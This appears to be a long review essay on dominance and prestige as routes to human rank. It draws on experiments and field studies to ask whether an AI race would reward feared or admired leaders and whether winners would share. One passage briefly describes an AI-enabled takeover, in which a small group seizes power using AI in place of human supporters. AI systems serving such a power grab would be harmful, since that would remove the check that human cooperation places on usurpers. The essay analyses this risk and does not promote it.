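# Dominance and prestige as routes to status, and which of them an AI race rewards

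## Rank through fear and rank through respect

Dominance and prestige are two routes to high rank in a human group. A person's rank is how much their wishes count, relative to other members', when the group divides resources, settles quarrels and makes decisions. Dominance is rank based on others' fear of harm, punishment or loss of resources. Prestige is rank that others freely grant to someone whose skill, knowledge or help they value. The distinction comes from evolutionary anthropology, and psychologists have since used it to study sports teams, student groups and Amazonian villages. It is also relevant to the AI race, in which companies or states compete to be first to build or control the most capable AI. Such a race may favor people whom others fear or people whom others admire, and the two kinds of winner may differ in how much they share afterwards.

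Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), use Henry Ford II as their example of dominance. Between 1945 and 1980, Ford built the family firm into the world's second-largest industrial corporation through erratic rages and by humiliating and punishing people at will. When subordinates argued, he reminded them, "My name is on the building." Maner and Case, in *Dominance and Prestige* (2016), illustrate prestige with an elder scientist who influences debates about how her field should run because colleagues admire her achievements, although they could ignore her and lose only good advice.

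Ford's managers and the scientist's colleagues both show deference, which means yielding to another person's wishes or judgment. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) identifies the key difference between the routes as whether people defer because they are coerced, as with dominance, or voluntarily, as with prestige. The two can look the same from the outside, and telling them apart requires knowing what would happen to a person who refused.

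Dominance and prestige are strategies anyone can use, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating them as types of person. A schoolteacher may frighten some pupils, who worry about marks and detentions, and earn the respect of others in the same class. In earlier ratings that Cheng and colleagues cite, dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated, so there is almost no way to predict whether people admire someone from whether they fear that person.

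### Deference as the price of learning

Rank through fear is easy to explain. When two animals want the same food and one would probably win a fight, the weaker avoids injury by giving way early, and the stronger gets the food without having to fight. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, describes hierarchies of this kind in species from chickens to chimpanzees. Rank through admiration is harder to explain, because the admirer gives labor, gifts and influence to someone who poses no threat.

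Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argued that people defer to prestigious individuals in exchange for access to their information. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, later set out the argument step by step, starting with copying. Humans rely on techniques they learn from one another, so a young hunter gains much more by copying an excellent hunter than by copying a mediocre one. Natural selection therefore favored learners who could rank the people around them and copy the best.

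Learners have to spend a long time close to a skilled hunter to pick up the details, and the hunter has room for only so many companions. So learners compete for a place by showing deference. They help with the hunter's projects, give way in conversation, praise the hunter in public and bring presents. The hunter benefits from this and tolerates their company in return. Cheng (2020) points out in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* that if the deference stops, a prestigious person can withhold the benefits or offer them to more willing followers.

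Prestige can then attract more prestige. A newcomer who cannot judge hunting can still see whom everyone else watches, flatters and imitates, and can save effort by doing the same. The newcomer also cannot tell which of the hunter's habits matter. Henrich and colleagues imagine a great hunter who sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before each shot, wears charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might explain his success, so the learner copies most of them. The theory therefore predicts that prestigious people will sway opinion even on subjects they have no special knowledge of.

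If followers are buying safety in one case and lessons in the other, they should behave differently:

| | Toward a dominant person | Toward a prestigious person |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | People avert their eyes | People watch closely, in order to learn |
| Proximity | People keep their distance | People seek the person out and linger |
| Feeling | Fear, stress, sometimes shame | Respect, admiration, liking |
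| Imitation | People comply, whatever they privately think | People take over opinions and habits, including irrelevant ones |

Gaze is the least reliable marker of the four, since people also keep an eye on someone who might hurt them.

The theory requires prestige to track skill at least roughly, but the field studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi review give mixed evidence for this. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim with a bow, the strength of his pull and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict prestige. Good Tsimane hunters earned respect but no extra say in village disputes, where schooling and fluent Spanish mattered. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019)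 found both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but no link between either kind and knowledge of the task. Admiration for the founder of an AI company is therefore only weak evidence that the founder is the most capable person in the field.

### How unequal can respect become?

Maner and Case describe prestige hierarchies as relatively flat and dominance hierarchies as steep. Newer work casts doubt on the flat part. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, built a simulation in which people repeatedly choose whom to copy. The weight that person *i* places on person *j* is

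w = (1 + P)^s × e^(−dD)

Here P is *j*'s prestige, which grows each time someone defers to *j* and decays over time. D is the distance between the two people, and d sets how much distance matters. The exponent s is prestige sensitivity. At s = 0 prestige has no effect, at s = 1 the weight rises in proportion to 1 + P, and above 1 it rises increasingly fast as P grows. When distance had no effect and s was 1.5 or more, all 400 simulated people ended up deferring to a single individual.

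Morgan and colleagues then measured s in 800 people. In groups of ten, participants judged whether a screen held more blue or more yellow dots, and in 40 of the 50 rounds they also chose a group member to copy. They could see how often the group had copied each member so far and how accurate each had recently been. The researchers estimated s at 2.76, which means that doubling 1 + P makes a person almost seven times as attractive to copy. Influence in the groups was accordingly unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47 (0 means that everyone has equal influence, and values near 1 mean that one person has nearly all of it). Participants relied on prestige most when they had little information about accuracy. Prestige weighed about 3.4 times as much as accuracy when they saw one past round of accuracy, but 0.4 times as much when they saw ten.

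Nobody in the experiment could threaten anyone, so free choice alone can give a very small number of people most of the influence. But the influence concerned only colored dots, and the most-copied player could not use it against the others.

Outside the laboratory, respect can often lead to the power to coerce. In parts of Melanesia an informal leader, whom anthropologists call a Big Man, first attracts followers through skill in gardening, oratory, war or magic. Henrich and colleagues describe the resulting support as a set of rings. The core consists of kin and of people who admire the leader and want to learn. Around them are people who have no interest in learning but want a share of what the organized core can produce. Farther out are people who comply because the core could hurt them. Zeng and colleagues see the same shift in large societies, where prestige can bring wealth and office,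 and with them control over other people's rewards and punishments. A company founder could gain this power without any change of character. Engineers might join out of admiration and make the firm rich, and the founder could then threaten suppliers, rivals or the engineers.

Lower-ranking people sometimes act to check or punish someone who dominates them. This is called leveling, and among hunter-gatherers it ranges from criticism and ridicule to ostracism and killing. Cheng argues that people rarely form coalitions against the prestigious. They mostly limit the material advantages of prestigious people instead. In many foraging societies, a successful hunter has no right to distribute the meat, and the hunter's family gets no larger share. Observers may therefore be crediting admired people with some sharing that the group's rules require.

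### Words that are easy to confuse

Dominance in this sense differs from market dominance, a company's hold over the sales or prices in its industry, because a firm can have nearly all the customers in a market and frighten none of them. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. Cheng and colleagues set it aside because it concerns groups, while their concept concerns individuals. Personality psychologists use "dominant" for people who are assertive and self-assured, but such people need not frighten anyone. Power, in most social psychology, means control over resources that other people need. It usually comes with a position, but a bully without one can still be dominant.

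Researchers disagree about whether dominance counts for much in humans, partly because of how one survey was worded. Durkee and colleagues, in *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), asked people in many countries which traits raise a person's status. The ability to harm others added little or nothing once they accounted for the ability to benefit others. Zeng and colleagues object that the questionnaire's terms for status already suggested prestige, and that some translations used the local word for prestige. Durkee and colleagues held to their conclusion in a 2021 reply. The objection to the survey is a good one, and when researchers measure dominance and prestige separately, both predict influence, as Tracy and Witkower restate in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (2026).

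Fear and respect explain why other people defer to a high-ranking person. Psychologists separately measure three motives that the high-ranking person may have. The dominance motive is a desire to coerce others, the prestige motive is a desire for admiration, and the leadership motive is a desire to take responsibility for a group. Leadership is a possible third category of motive because someone may want to run things while caring little about being feared or admired. It is less clearly a third route to rank, because a person who takes charge still needs others to go along, and they will do so out of fear, respect or a mixture of the two.

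### Whose cooperation a contestant needs

Whether dominance or prestige works better in a given contest depends a good deal on whose help the contestant needs and whether the contestant can compel it. Zeng and colleagues use the term "leverage" for the power subordinates have when they supply something that nobody can force out of them. Subordinates have more leverage when they can easily leave for another group, because they are then harder to bully. Widespread leverage makes primate hierarchies less despotic. The concept comes from work on apes and small human societies, so applying it to AI companies is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

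A company in an AI race needs researchers and engineers. It can threaten their pay or their jobs, but it cannot order anyone to have a good idea, and skilled staff can leave for a rival. It also needs investors, who can refuse the next round of funding but have much less control over money they have already invested, and customers, who can switch unless switching has become too costly. A government can regulate the company, cancel its contracts or take it to court, while the company mostly has to persuade the government. A state that enters the race itself can use more force than a company can, because it can tax, conscript and seize property.

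A contestant may need prestige with staff and investors while also gaining from dominance over suppliers or smaller rivals. The mix can shift as the race goes on. Staff have leverage because the work depends on them. If AI systems take over the work, that leverage shrinks, and leaders risk less by frightening people. Earlier usurpers needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. In an AI-enabled takeover, the extreme case of this shift, a person or small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters.

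### Three questions about the winner

To judge whether the winner of an AI race would share, we need to ask who would win, how holding that position would change the winner, and how much the winner would then give.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the heads of AI companies gave away less than other people do. The contest might have favored people who were already stingy, which would be a selection effect. Or holding power or status might have made ordinary people stingy, which would be a position effect. A single comparison between leaders and everyone else can't distinguish the two. A researcher has to follow the same people as they gain rank, or assign high positions by lottery. Choosing different people helps against a selection effect but does little against a position effect. Zeng and colleagues cite work linking high dominance to lower inhibition and a duller sense of social threat. This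 fits a position effect if the rank came first and a selection effect if the temperament did.

The dictator game is a common laboratory measure of giving. One player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who cannot refuse or retaliate. The amount handed over therefore shows how much someone gives without pressure from the recipient.

Researchers often report such results per standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84 percent of people.

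Leaders who rise through prestige seem more likely to share than those who rise through dominance. Cheng's review describes prestigious people as kind and exceptionally generous, and dominant people as inclined to put themselves first. But generosity also helps people gain status. Public gifts display ability and attract followers, and a Big Man gives away the proceeds of his followers' work partly to put others in his debt. In the models of Henrich and colleagues, a cooperative leader benefits because followers copy the cooperation and the group becomes a better place to live, but natural selection favors such leaders only when groups are relatively small. An AI race has worldwide stakes, and a winner whose machines had replaced the followers would have little reason to seek anyone's loyalty through generosity.

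## Strangers solving a problem together

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether an adult can gain rank by frightening people. One camp holds that groups give influence to members who seem competent, generous and committed, and that bullying doesn't work. Another holds that human hierarchies rest on threats, as those of many other animals do. Each camp has evidence, but it comes from different groups, which may have differed in what they tolerated. Cheng and colleagues therefore set up an experiment in which both dominance and prestige could succeed or fail within the same group. If either camp is right, only the route it favors should bring influence once the researchers allow for the other. If there are two routes, both should.

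### The moon task

The researchers randomly assigned 191 students at the University of British Columbia to 36 groups of four to six strangers, 18 groups of men and 18 of women. In the task, called Lost on the Moon, students imagined a crash landing and ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks, signal flares and a heating unit, by their usefulness for survival. Each student first ranked the items alone. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on one list, while two cameras recorded the discussion. If the list scored well against an answer key, every member received a $5 bonus.

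Afterwards the students privately rated one another on scales from 1 to 7. Eight statements measured dominance (one was "I am afraid of him/her") and eight measured prestige (one was "I respect and admire him/her"). Other statements measured liking and influence, such as whether the person had led the task. Some people give everyone high marks, so the researchers used a statistical model to remove each rater's habits and keep the group's shared view of each member.

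People in the room may talk themselves into thinking well of whoever came out on top. As a check, two research assistants who knew neither the students nor the hypotheses watched every recording and made their own ratings. The last measure of influence did not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers compared each student's private list with the list the group finally agreed on:

influence = −(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + … + |p₁₅ − g₁₅|)

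Here p is the place a student gave an item and g is the place the group gave it. A student whose list the group adopted unchanged would score 0. The average score was about −38, a difference of roughly two and a half places per item.

The table shows how strongly group members' ratings of dominance and prestige correlated with each outcome. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

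| Outcome | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's list to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Likability, as outside observers judged it | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were each associated with more influence on all three measures. Members whom others found more dominant seemed more influential in 35 of the 36 groups, and more prestigious members did in 31. Students who scored high on both had no additional influence beyond the two separate advantages.

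Group members liked the prestigious students a great deal and were indifferent overall to the dominant ones. Zeng and colleagues report that this differed by sex. Women liked dominant women less (a correlation of −0.24), while how much men liked other men was almost unrelated to dominance (0.08). Dominance still predicted influence when the researchers held liking constant, so the dominant students' influence did not come from being liked.

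### How much fear was there?

The large correlations in the top row are somewhat suspect. The same people rated dominance and influence in one sitting, minutes after the discussion, and a student who has just won an argument may look domineering because of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether dominance or influence came first. The outside observers' ratings help because they come from a separate source, but the observers also knew who had prevailed.

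Comparing the lists avoids this problem, but it shows only small effects. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences between students. Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in perceived influence but only 12 percent of the variation on this measure. The measure is also flawed, because a student whose private list already resembled everyone else's would score as influential without having persuaded anybody. When the researchers used outside observers' ratings of dominance and prestige instead of group members' ratings, the correlations dropped to 0.11 and 0.13, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

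There was also little fear in the room. The average dominance rating was 2.34 out of 7, against 4.93 for prestige. The data fit two readings. Dominance may be so powerful that even a trace of it, among students with nothing to threaten each other with, went with that much apparent influence. Or, at such low levels, the scale may have mostly picked up pushiness, and the "dominant" students may have been people who talked a lot and interrupted while the others let them.

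Another limit is that the researchers count people as dominant only if others fear them. In earlier experiments by other psychologists, an actor behaved in a domineering way, the group resisted, and the actor gained no influence. Cheng and colleagues set these results aside as failed attempts because nobody was afraid of the actor. That is reasonable if the question is whether feared people have influence, but it also means that a student who tried to intimidate the group and got laughed at would count as low in dominance. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often intimidation backfires, which someone deciding whether to try it would want to know.

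In a second study the researchers treated attention as a sign of rank. They tracked the eyes of 59 other students as each watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the discussions. The viewers then rated the three on dominance and prestige. After allowing for how long each person spoke and where they sat, viewers looked at a person for about 1.6 seconds longer over the two minutes for each extra point of dominance, and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. (The article's text gives 2.11 seconds for dominance, but its table of results shows that 2.11 is the test statistic.) Two minutes of clips were enough for the viewers' ratings to agree closely with those of the people who had been in the room, though the comparison covers only 12 people on screen. Gaze is weaker evidence of influence, since a viewer can watch someone on a screen without deferring to them.

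### Sixteen weeks of the same groups

A group that meets for 20 minutes has little time to learn whether its loudest member is knowledgeable, and no time to discuss that member in private. *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) followed 263 students at a North American university through a 16-week course. The students worked in 66 randomly assigned groups of three to five on a project worth 30 percent of their grade. They spent four hours a week together in person and rated one another in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

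In week 2 the moon result held up. Prestige and dominance each went with higher rank, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.20 after allowing for the other. The researchers then used a model that estimates how a change in one rating predicts later changes in another:

| Effect over time | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige on later rank | 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Dominance on later rank | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.38 |
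| Rank on later prestige | 1.10 | 0.66 to 1.58 |
| Rank on later dominance | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.47 |

Under the model, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. Prestige raised rank as the semester went on. The interval for dominance includes zero, so dominance may have had no effect.

Dominance may have kept earning students rank after the first day. The interval for its effect reaches 0.38, which is above the best estimate for prestige, and Redhead and colleagues call the result for dominance inconclusive. They suspect that leveling wore the dominant students down, but they did not measure it. Classmates still noticed who was dominant, since changes in a student's dominance rating lasted longer than changes in prestige.

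The largest effect in the table is that of rank on later prestige. Students who gained rank, for whatever reason, went on to gain respect. This fits the copying theory, but it makes results from a single survey hard to interpret. If researchers find that the people in charge are widely admired, the admiration may have come after the position.

In their longitudinal study "Two Ways to Stay at the Top", Kaylene McClanahan, Jon Maner and Joey Cheng concluded that prestige and dominance are both viable strategies for gaining and keeping rank. Zeng and colleagues cite the study as part of their evidence that dominance works for adults. Redhead and colleagues' conclusion differs in tone, but their interval for dominance was so wide that the two results can both be right. Whether dominance lasts in student groups is an open question, and the case that prestige lasts is stronger.

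### Fourteen years of work

Careers are closer to a contest for lasting control than student projects, which end with the semester. Cameron Anderson, a leading advocate of the view that competence and generosity bring status, tested whether unpleasant people do better at work. *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and Soto, 2020) reports two preregistered studies. Anderson and colleagues measured how disagreeable people were before they entered the labor market and, about 14 years later, how much power they had in their organizations.

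The researchers measured the trait first, so a link with later power would have pointed to a selection effect. They found no meaningful link, and selfish, combative and manipulative people had no advantage in reaching power.

Medical Xpress (2020) reported that disagreeable people tended to behave dominantly, which gave them an edge, but they also did less for others, and the two effects canceled out. Zeng and colleagues count the study as evidence for dominance, since aggressive behavior predicted both higher positions and more power in the eyes of others. Anderson and colleagues use the same data but put the opposite message in their title, because they focus on disagreeable people, who were the most prone to dominant behavior and did not get ahead.

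If that is right, the person best placed to rise is one who can frighten people when it is useful and look after allies the rest of the time. Zeng and colleagues quote the psychologist Patricia Hawley, who also found that children who mix coercion with helpfulness are the most successful at getting what they want, partly because the helpfulness softens the consequences of the aggression. The moon task showed no extra gain from the mixture, but it lasted only 20 minutes, which leaves little time to build alliances. This is an uncomfortable possibility for the AI race, because a contest may screen out openly selfish people and still reward those who are generous only while they need allies. From the outside, these people would look the same as people who are always generous.

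Anderson cautioned that the findings do not directly cover electoral politics, though a politician also needs allies and may lose them through toxic behavior. The studies also did not test whether people become more selfish and disagreeable once they have power, which Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society's research digest, suggested someone should study.

### Quiz teams in Cornwall

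Brand and Mesoudi used the rating scales from the moon task with groups that already existed. They recruited 30 teams of five, with an average age of 46, from sports clubs, bands, businesses, volunteer groups and chess clubs in Cornwall, in southwest England. Participants answered 40 general-knowledge questions, each with two options (does a camel weigh 48 kilograms or 480?), first alone and then as a team. The prize for the best team was £500. Each person then voted secretly for a teammate to answer a bonus round for the team, with another £500 at stake. Finally, the teammates rated one another.

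As in Canada, the people who swayed the discussion got higher ratings for both prestige and dominance. But neither rating had anything to do with how many questions a person had answered correctly. The vote, by contrast, went to the high scorers, although nobody had seen anyone else's score. Prestige and dominance did not predict it. The teams had evidently worked out during the discussion who knew things, and this changed neither whom they respected nor whom they feared. (The vote was not a pure reading of knowledge. Women were less likely to win it than men with the same scores.)

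A person's existing role did predict ratings for both prestige and dominance. Before the quiz, participants had named the most influential member of their group, such as a team captain or an administrator. People named by at least three teammates received higher ratings on both measures. Brand and Mesoudi suggest that respect for someone's rowing or chess does not carry over to quizzes, or that reputations in a settled group change too slowly for one evening to alter them. Both explanations of the ratings seem plausible to me, but the vote is more informative. When people had to choose someone for a job with money at stake, they ignored rank and chose the person who could do it.

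That is encouraging, but only up to a point, because the representative answered eight questions and then went back to being a teammate. The voters in Cornwall did not have to choose someone who would then control their salaries or their company, which is a different sort of decision.

### Do people grant status for the power to hurt?

The strongest challenge to the claim that dominance is a route to rank in humans comes from *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation*, the survey by Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss whose wording was discussed in the previous section. They began with 240 behaviors, traits and events, such as "being physically strong", "being unreliable" and "doing work for charity". In 14 countries, 2,751 people, most of them students, judged how much each would raise or lower a person's status in the eyes of their peers. Separately, 425 Americans judged what each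 item revealed about a person's ability to benefit others, willingness to benefit them, ability to harm them, or willingness to harm them for selfish ends.

Each of the four qualities, taken alone, was associated with higher status. The researchers then entered all four into one model to estimate the effect of each with the other three held constant. The two benefit measures still had strong effects, between 0.28 and 0.60 of a standard deviation of status for each standard deviation of the quality. The ability to harm had a small effect for men (0.11) and no reliable effect for women (0.06). The willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either.

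Durkee and colleagues argue that the ability to harm looks useful for gaining status because it usually comes with the ability to benefit others. A strong, forceful person can punish freeloaders and defend the group, and others grant status for the protection. Without that protection, the ability to hurt people brings almost no status. On this view, Henry Ford II had influence because he saved the company, and his rages were at best incidental.

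They also object to experiments like the moon task. Strangers who meet for 20 minutes may not behave like members of a real community. And some statements on the dominance scale blur the line between harming and helping. One describes a person who tries to control others rather than let them control him or her, which might fit either a bully or a good organizer.

Besides objecting to the wording, Zeng and colleagues argue that if the ability to harm and the ability to help are so strongly correlated in the survey, a model that separates them will give unreliable results. Reanalyses designed to deal with this found that dominance plays an important role, though a smaller one than prestige. The correlation may come from the survey itself, since it largely disappears when people rate actual members of their own group.

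They also make a more basic point. Dominance gets a person their way against other people's wishes, so asking people what earns status in their eyes is a poor way to detect it, just as asking households what they chose to give away would be a poor way to measure burglary. I think this is the best argument in the exchange. The survey is good evidence about whom people would grant status to if they could choose, but a contest for control is partly about whether they keep that choice.

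Evidence on who gets their way is more favorable to dominance, with complications. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, dominant men are more likely to win disputes. Among the Chabu, former hunter-gatherers in Ethiopia, dominance raises the chance of becoming a leader, more so for men than for women. In a set of ethnographic records, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59 percent of the traditional societies. But researchers in small societies often measure dominance by physical strength, which is useful for other things, so the objection from Durkee and colleagues still partly applies. In one pair of studies that Cheng and colleagues cite, physical maturity, threats and grabbing best predicted influence among children aged 9 to 13, but were unrelated to it at 14 to 17. Skeptics take this to mean that people stop tolerating bullies as they grow up.

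The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zeng and colleagues accept that prestige may often matter more than dominance. Durkee and colleagues accept that a coalition may benefit from harming outsiders, because its members share the proceeds. An AI race between companies or states is a contest between coalitions of this kind. An engineer may admire their chief executive for conduct that a smaller competitor fears, and in that case the competitor is not protected by people's tendency, found in the survey, to reward those who benefit them.

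### From a $5 bonus to lasting control

Group members in the moon task had little to fight over. They all wanted a good list and would all receive the same bonus, and giving way to a pushy member cost at most a few dollars. People who yield when so little is at stake might resist hard if the pushy member wanted their jobs, so the experiment may exaggerate how well dominance works. It may also understate it, since no student could fire another, withhold shares or take anyone to court. Because the error could run in either direction, we can infer very little about a boardroom from the size of the effects.

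The speed of the effects is more informative. Both kinds of rank appeared within 20 minutes among strangers, and some decisive moments in an AI race, such as an emergency negotiation, could also involve people who barely know each other. A domineering person may do well there before the others have had time to judge them accurately. In the student groups, that early advantage led to no demonstrable later gain, but those students had no way to make it permanent. They had no formal leaders, and a member who got their way in week 2 had to win the argument again in week 6.

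A company is different. Redhead and colleagues would expect dominance to last under certain conditions, and a large AI firm seems to meet several of them: formal power over rewards and punishments, a group so big and scattered that each person bears only a little of the harm, and a leader who can push out rivals or reorganize the group so that opponents cannot unite. Someone who won control by intimidation in the first month could use the powers of the job to keep it. They also found that rank itself brought respect. If that holds outside the classroom, an intimidating founder who kept control for long enough might come to be widely admired, and later observers would have trouble telling whether the founder had risen through dominance or prestige.

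The moon task didn't test what such a person would do with the winnings. The researchers fixed the split in advance at $5 each, so even the most influential student didn't decide how much the others got.

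## Four Colombian communities

Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, asked 496 adults in four rural Colombian communities which of their neighbors they considered prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening. The same adults played three games for real money, in which each player's choices affected how much other people received. Redhead also led the 16-week study of student groups, but these players were neighbors who would go on living together afterwards. Their choices show how people treat neighbors they fear or respect, and what those neighbors give them.

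### Coins on photographs

The coastal community lives mainly from fishing and wage labor, and no road connects it to the rest of the country. People in the lowland community farm and pan for gold in the rainforest. A small highland community next to the lowland one grows coffee and sugarcane. The fourth community is on the high plain near Bogotá, and many of its residents work for flower companies. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same people and games, describes most residents as poor. Guerrilla and paramilitary violence had affected the coastal and lowland communities, and many people there had fled their birthplaces.

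The researchers spread photographs of a community's adults over four boards. Participants answered each question in private by placing colored tokens on the photographs. Green tokens marked people they found especially prestigious or worthy of respect, and purple tokens marked people they found especially contemptible. Further rounds covered dominance and passivity, trust and distrust, and liking and fear. Most participants named about seven to ten people per question.

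The games used the same boards:

- In the giving game, players received 20 to 30 coins of 1,000 pesos and could put them on any photograph, including their own.
- In the taking game, a coin already lay on every photograph, and players could leave it there or pocket it.
- In the punishment game, players received 15,000 pesos, which they could keep or spend on red tokens. Each token cost 1,000 pesos and took 4,000 from the person whose photograph it landed on.

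The stakes were about two days' pay at the national minimum wage. The researchers paid out every decision in full, but players never learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them. A player therefore couldn't earn gratitude by giving, and could punish a frightening neighbor without risking revenge.

Players took the coin from more than half of the other players' photographs in three communities, and from 41 percent in the highland community. Punishment occurred in fewer than one in a hundred possible pairs. The highland players punished only 17 times, so any estimate of whom they preferred to punish is unreliable.

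### How people treated neighbors they respected or feared

The table compares how players treated people they had named as prestigious or dominant with how they treated others.

| | Toward people they considered prestigious | Toward people they considered dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | Much more | Somewhat more (less in the highland community) |
| Trust, liking and friendship | Much more | Somewhat more (less in the highland community) |
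| Taking | Less | More (less on the coast) |
| Punishment | Less | More |
| Distrust | Less | More |
| Fear | Less (no difference on the coast) | More |

Prestige was an advantage in nearly every respect. Dominance brought some gifts and friends, but it was more strongly associated with being distrusted and feared than with being trusted or liked, and more strongly with being taken from and punished than with being given money. Over the three games combined, people known for dominance ended up with less money from others, while those known for prestige ended up with more. The highland exception may be due to the small sample. Redhead and colleagues suggest that the most dominant of the 45 players there may have had particularly bad reputations.

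People gave more to neighbors they considered dominant and also punished them more. Redhead and colleagues think the gifts reflect a link between dominance and authority in local matters, which makes a dominant person worth having as a friend. Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen (2025), in *The Multi-Capital Leadership Theory*, argue more generally that leaders often help a group by harming some of its members, for example by punishing someone who breaks a ritual rule. The person punished and the people who wanted the rule enforced will feel differently about such a leader.

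In their 2024 analysis, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues found that players took from and punished people they considered selfish. The 2025 analysis does not include ratings of selfishness, so it is unclear whether players punished dominant neighbors for pushing people around or for being stingy, and the same people may well do both.

### Leveling without the risk of revenge

Taking from dominant people and paying to punish them are both forms of leveling. Most earlier evidence for leveling came from ethnographers' accounts and from experiments with hypothetical scenarios. Henrich and colleagues recount that in the Kalahari, a hunter's band insults the meat he brings home to "cool his heart", and a hunter who has had a few successes in a row may take time off to avoid envy. Redhead and colleagues could count acts of leveling between particular people and measure their cost in pesos. A player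 who bought a red token gave up 1,000 pesos to impose a loss on a neighbor and got nothing else in return.

That is a small sacrifice compared with what leveling usually requires. Cheng points out that everyone benefits when a group reins in a dominant member, but each person who joins in risks retaliation or injury. Somebody also has to recruit the others and make sure they do their part. The dominant person can send allies against dissenters, restrict what people know and turn group members against one another. The games removed all of these obstacles, since one player could act alone and in secret. The results are good evidence that people want to level dominant neighbors, but they don't show whether people would succeed in doing so openly.

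Redhead and colleagues say leveling tends to fail in two situations. If the dominant person has institutional power, leveling may be difficult, slow or impossible. If some group members benefit from that person's high rank, they have no reason to lower it and may try to strengthen their relationship with that person instead. Gangs and mafias are the clearest case, because insiders value their ties to a boss who openly threatens everyone else.

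Both situations could arise in an AI company. Some employees might vote against a feared chief executive in a secret ballot but say nothing at work, especially if they own shares. Institutions can also make dominance less effective. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to work better where people have no access to courts and other state bodies, because these usually penalize the methods that dominant people rely on.

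Prestige does not always protect people from leveling. According to Cheng, people may become hostile to someone whose recognition seems undeserved or whose success benefits no one else, and this hostility is most common in people with the least prestige. The Colombian players mostly spared the people they respected, even though they could have taken from them secretly.

### What high-ranking people gave

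The researchers also looked at giving in the other direction. For example, if Ana considers Luis prestigious, is Luis more likely to give coins to her? Luis may give to many people, and Ana may receive coins from many people, so the statistical model adjusts for both to isolate what is specific to the pair. The table shows how strongly one person's view of another correlated with the other person's giving in return.

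| Community | Players | Link between being considered prestigious and giving to that admirer | Link between being considered dominant and giving to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 186 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Lowland | 154 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Highland | 45 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Altiplano | 111 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

People tended to give to those who respected them. They also gave slightly more to those who considered them dominant, except in the highland community, where the estimate is close to zero and its interval runs from −0.16 to 0.07. The difference between the two routes is large and appears in every community.

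These figures show whom people gave to, not whether prestigious people gave away more overall. Redhead and colleagues also added up what each player gained from their own decisions: the coins they kept in the giving game, the coins they took from others and the money they did not spend on punishment. Neither reputation was strongly associated with this total, so although respected people favored their admirers, they did not clearly keep less for themselves than other people did.

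The total is a crude measure of selfishness. The taking game supplied more than half of the money at stake in every community, so the total could easily hide a modest difference in giving. The total is also higher for people who kept their money in the punishment game, although sparing their neighbors is hardly selfish. Comparing the giving game alone would have been more useful.

Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people are sometimes generous in order to keep the support of a small circle. That may be true of daily life, but it cannot fully explain why players favored their admirers when giving out coins, because the recipients never learned who had sent them. The players may have carried over habits from existing relationships. If Luis often shares fish with Ana, she has a reason to respect him, and he may think of her first when he has coins to hand out. The study recorded reputations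 and choices only once, so it can't establish whether the respect or the generosity came first. Experiments that measure people's motives before they divide money anonymously test more directly whether people who seek prestige are generous when nobody is watching.

A Colombian farmer who favors admirers is giving to neighbors, and in a small community those admirers may include many of the people who need help. The winner of an AI race would affect billions of strangers, and could be sincerely generous to supporters while leaving nearly everyone else with nothing.

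### Eight years of food and labor

Behavior in a private game played for coins is a poor measure of how neighbors help one another. Von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, followed the men of one Tsimane village in Bolivia from 2009 to 2017. In three rounds, the men listed who had shared food with them or helped them hunt, fish or farm in the previous six months. A random third of the men also ranked photographs of the others by respect and by influence in community debates. The rankings seem accurate, since men who ranked high on influence also spoke more often at village meetings.

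Men with higher status were more likely to become someone's helper. Each step up a ten-step status scale multiplied the odds by 1.06, so if the effect is the same at every step, a man at the top has about 1.7 times the odds of a man at the bottom. The interval for that estimate runs from 1.00 to 1.13, however, so the true effect could be close to nothing. A single survey in a second village gave almost the same estimate, 1.05. Being close kin multiplied the odds by 1.81, and having already received help from someone multiplied them by 4.59.

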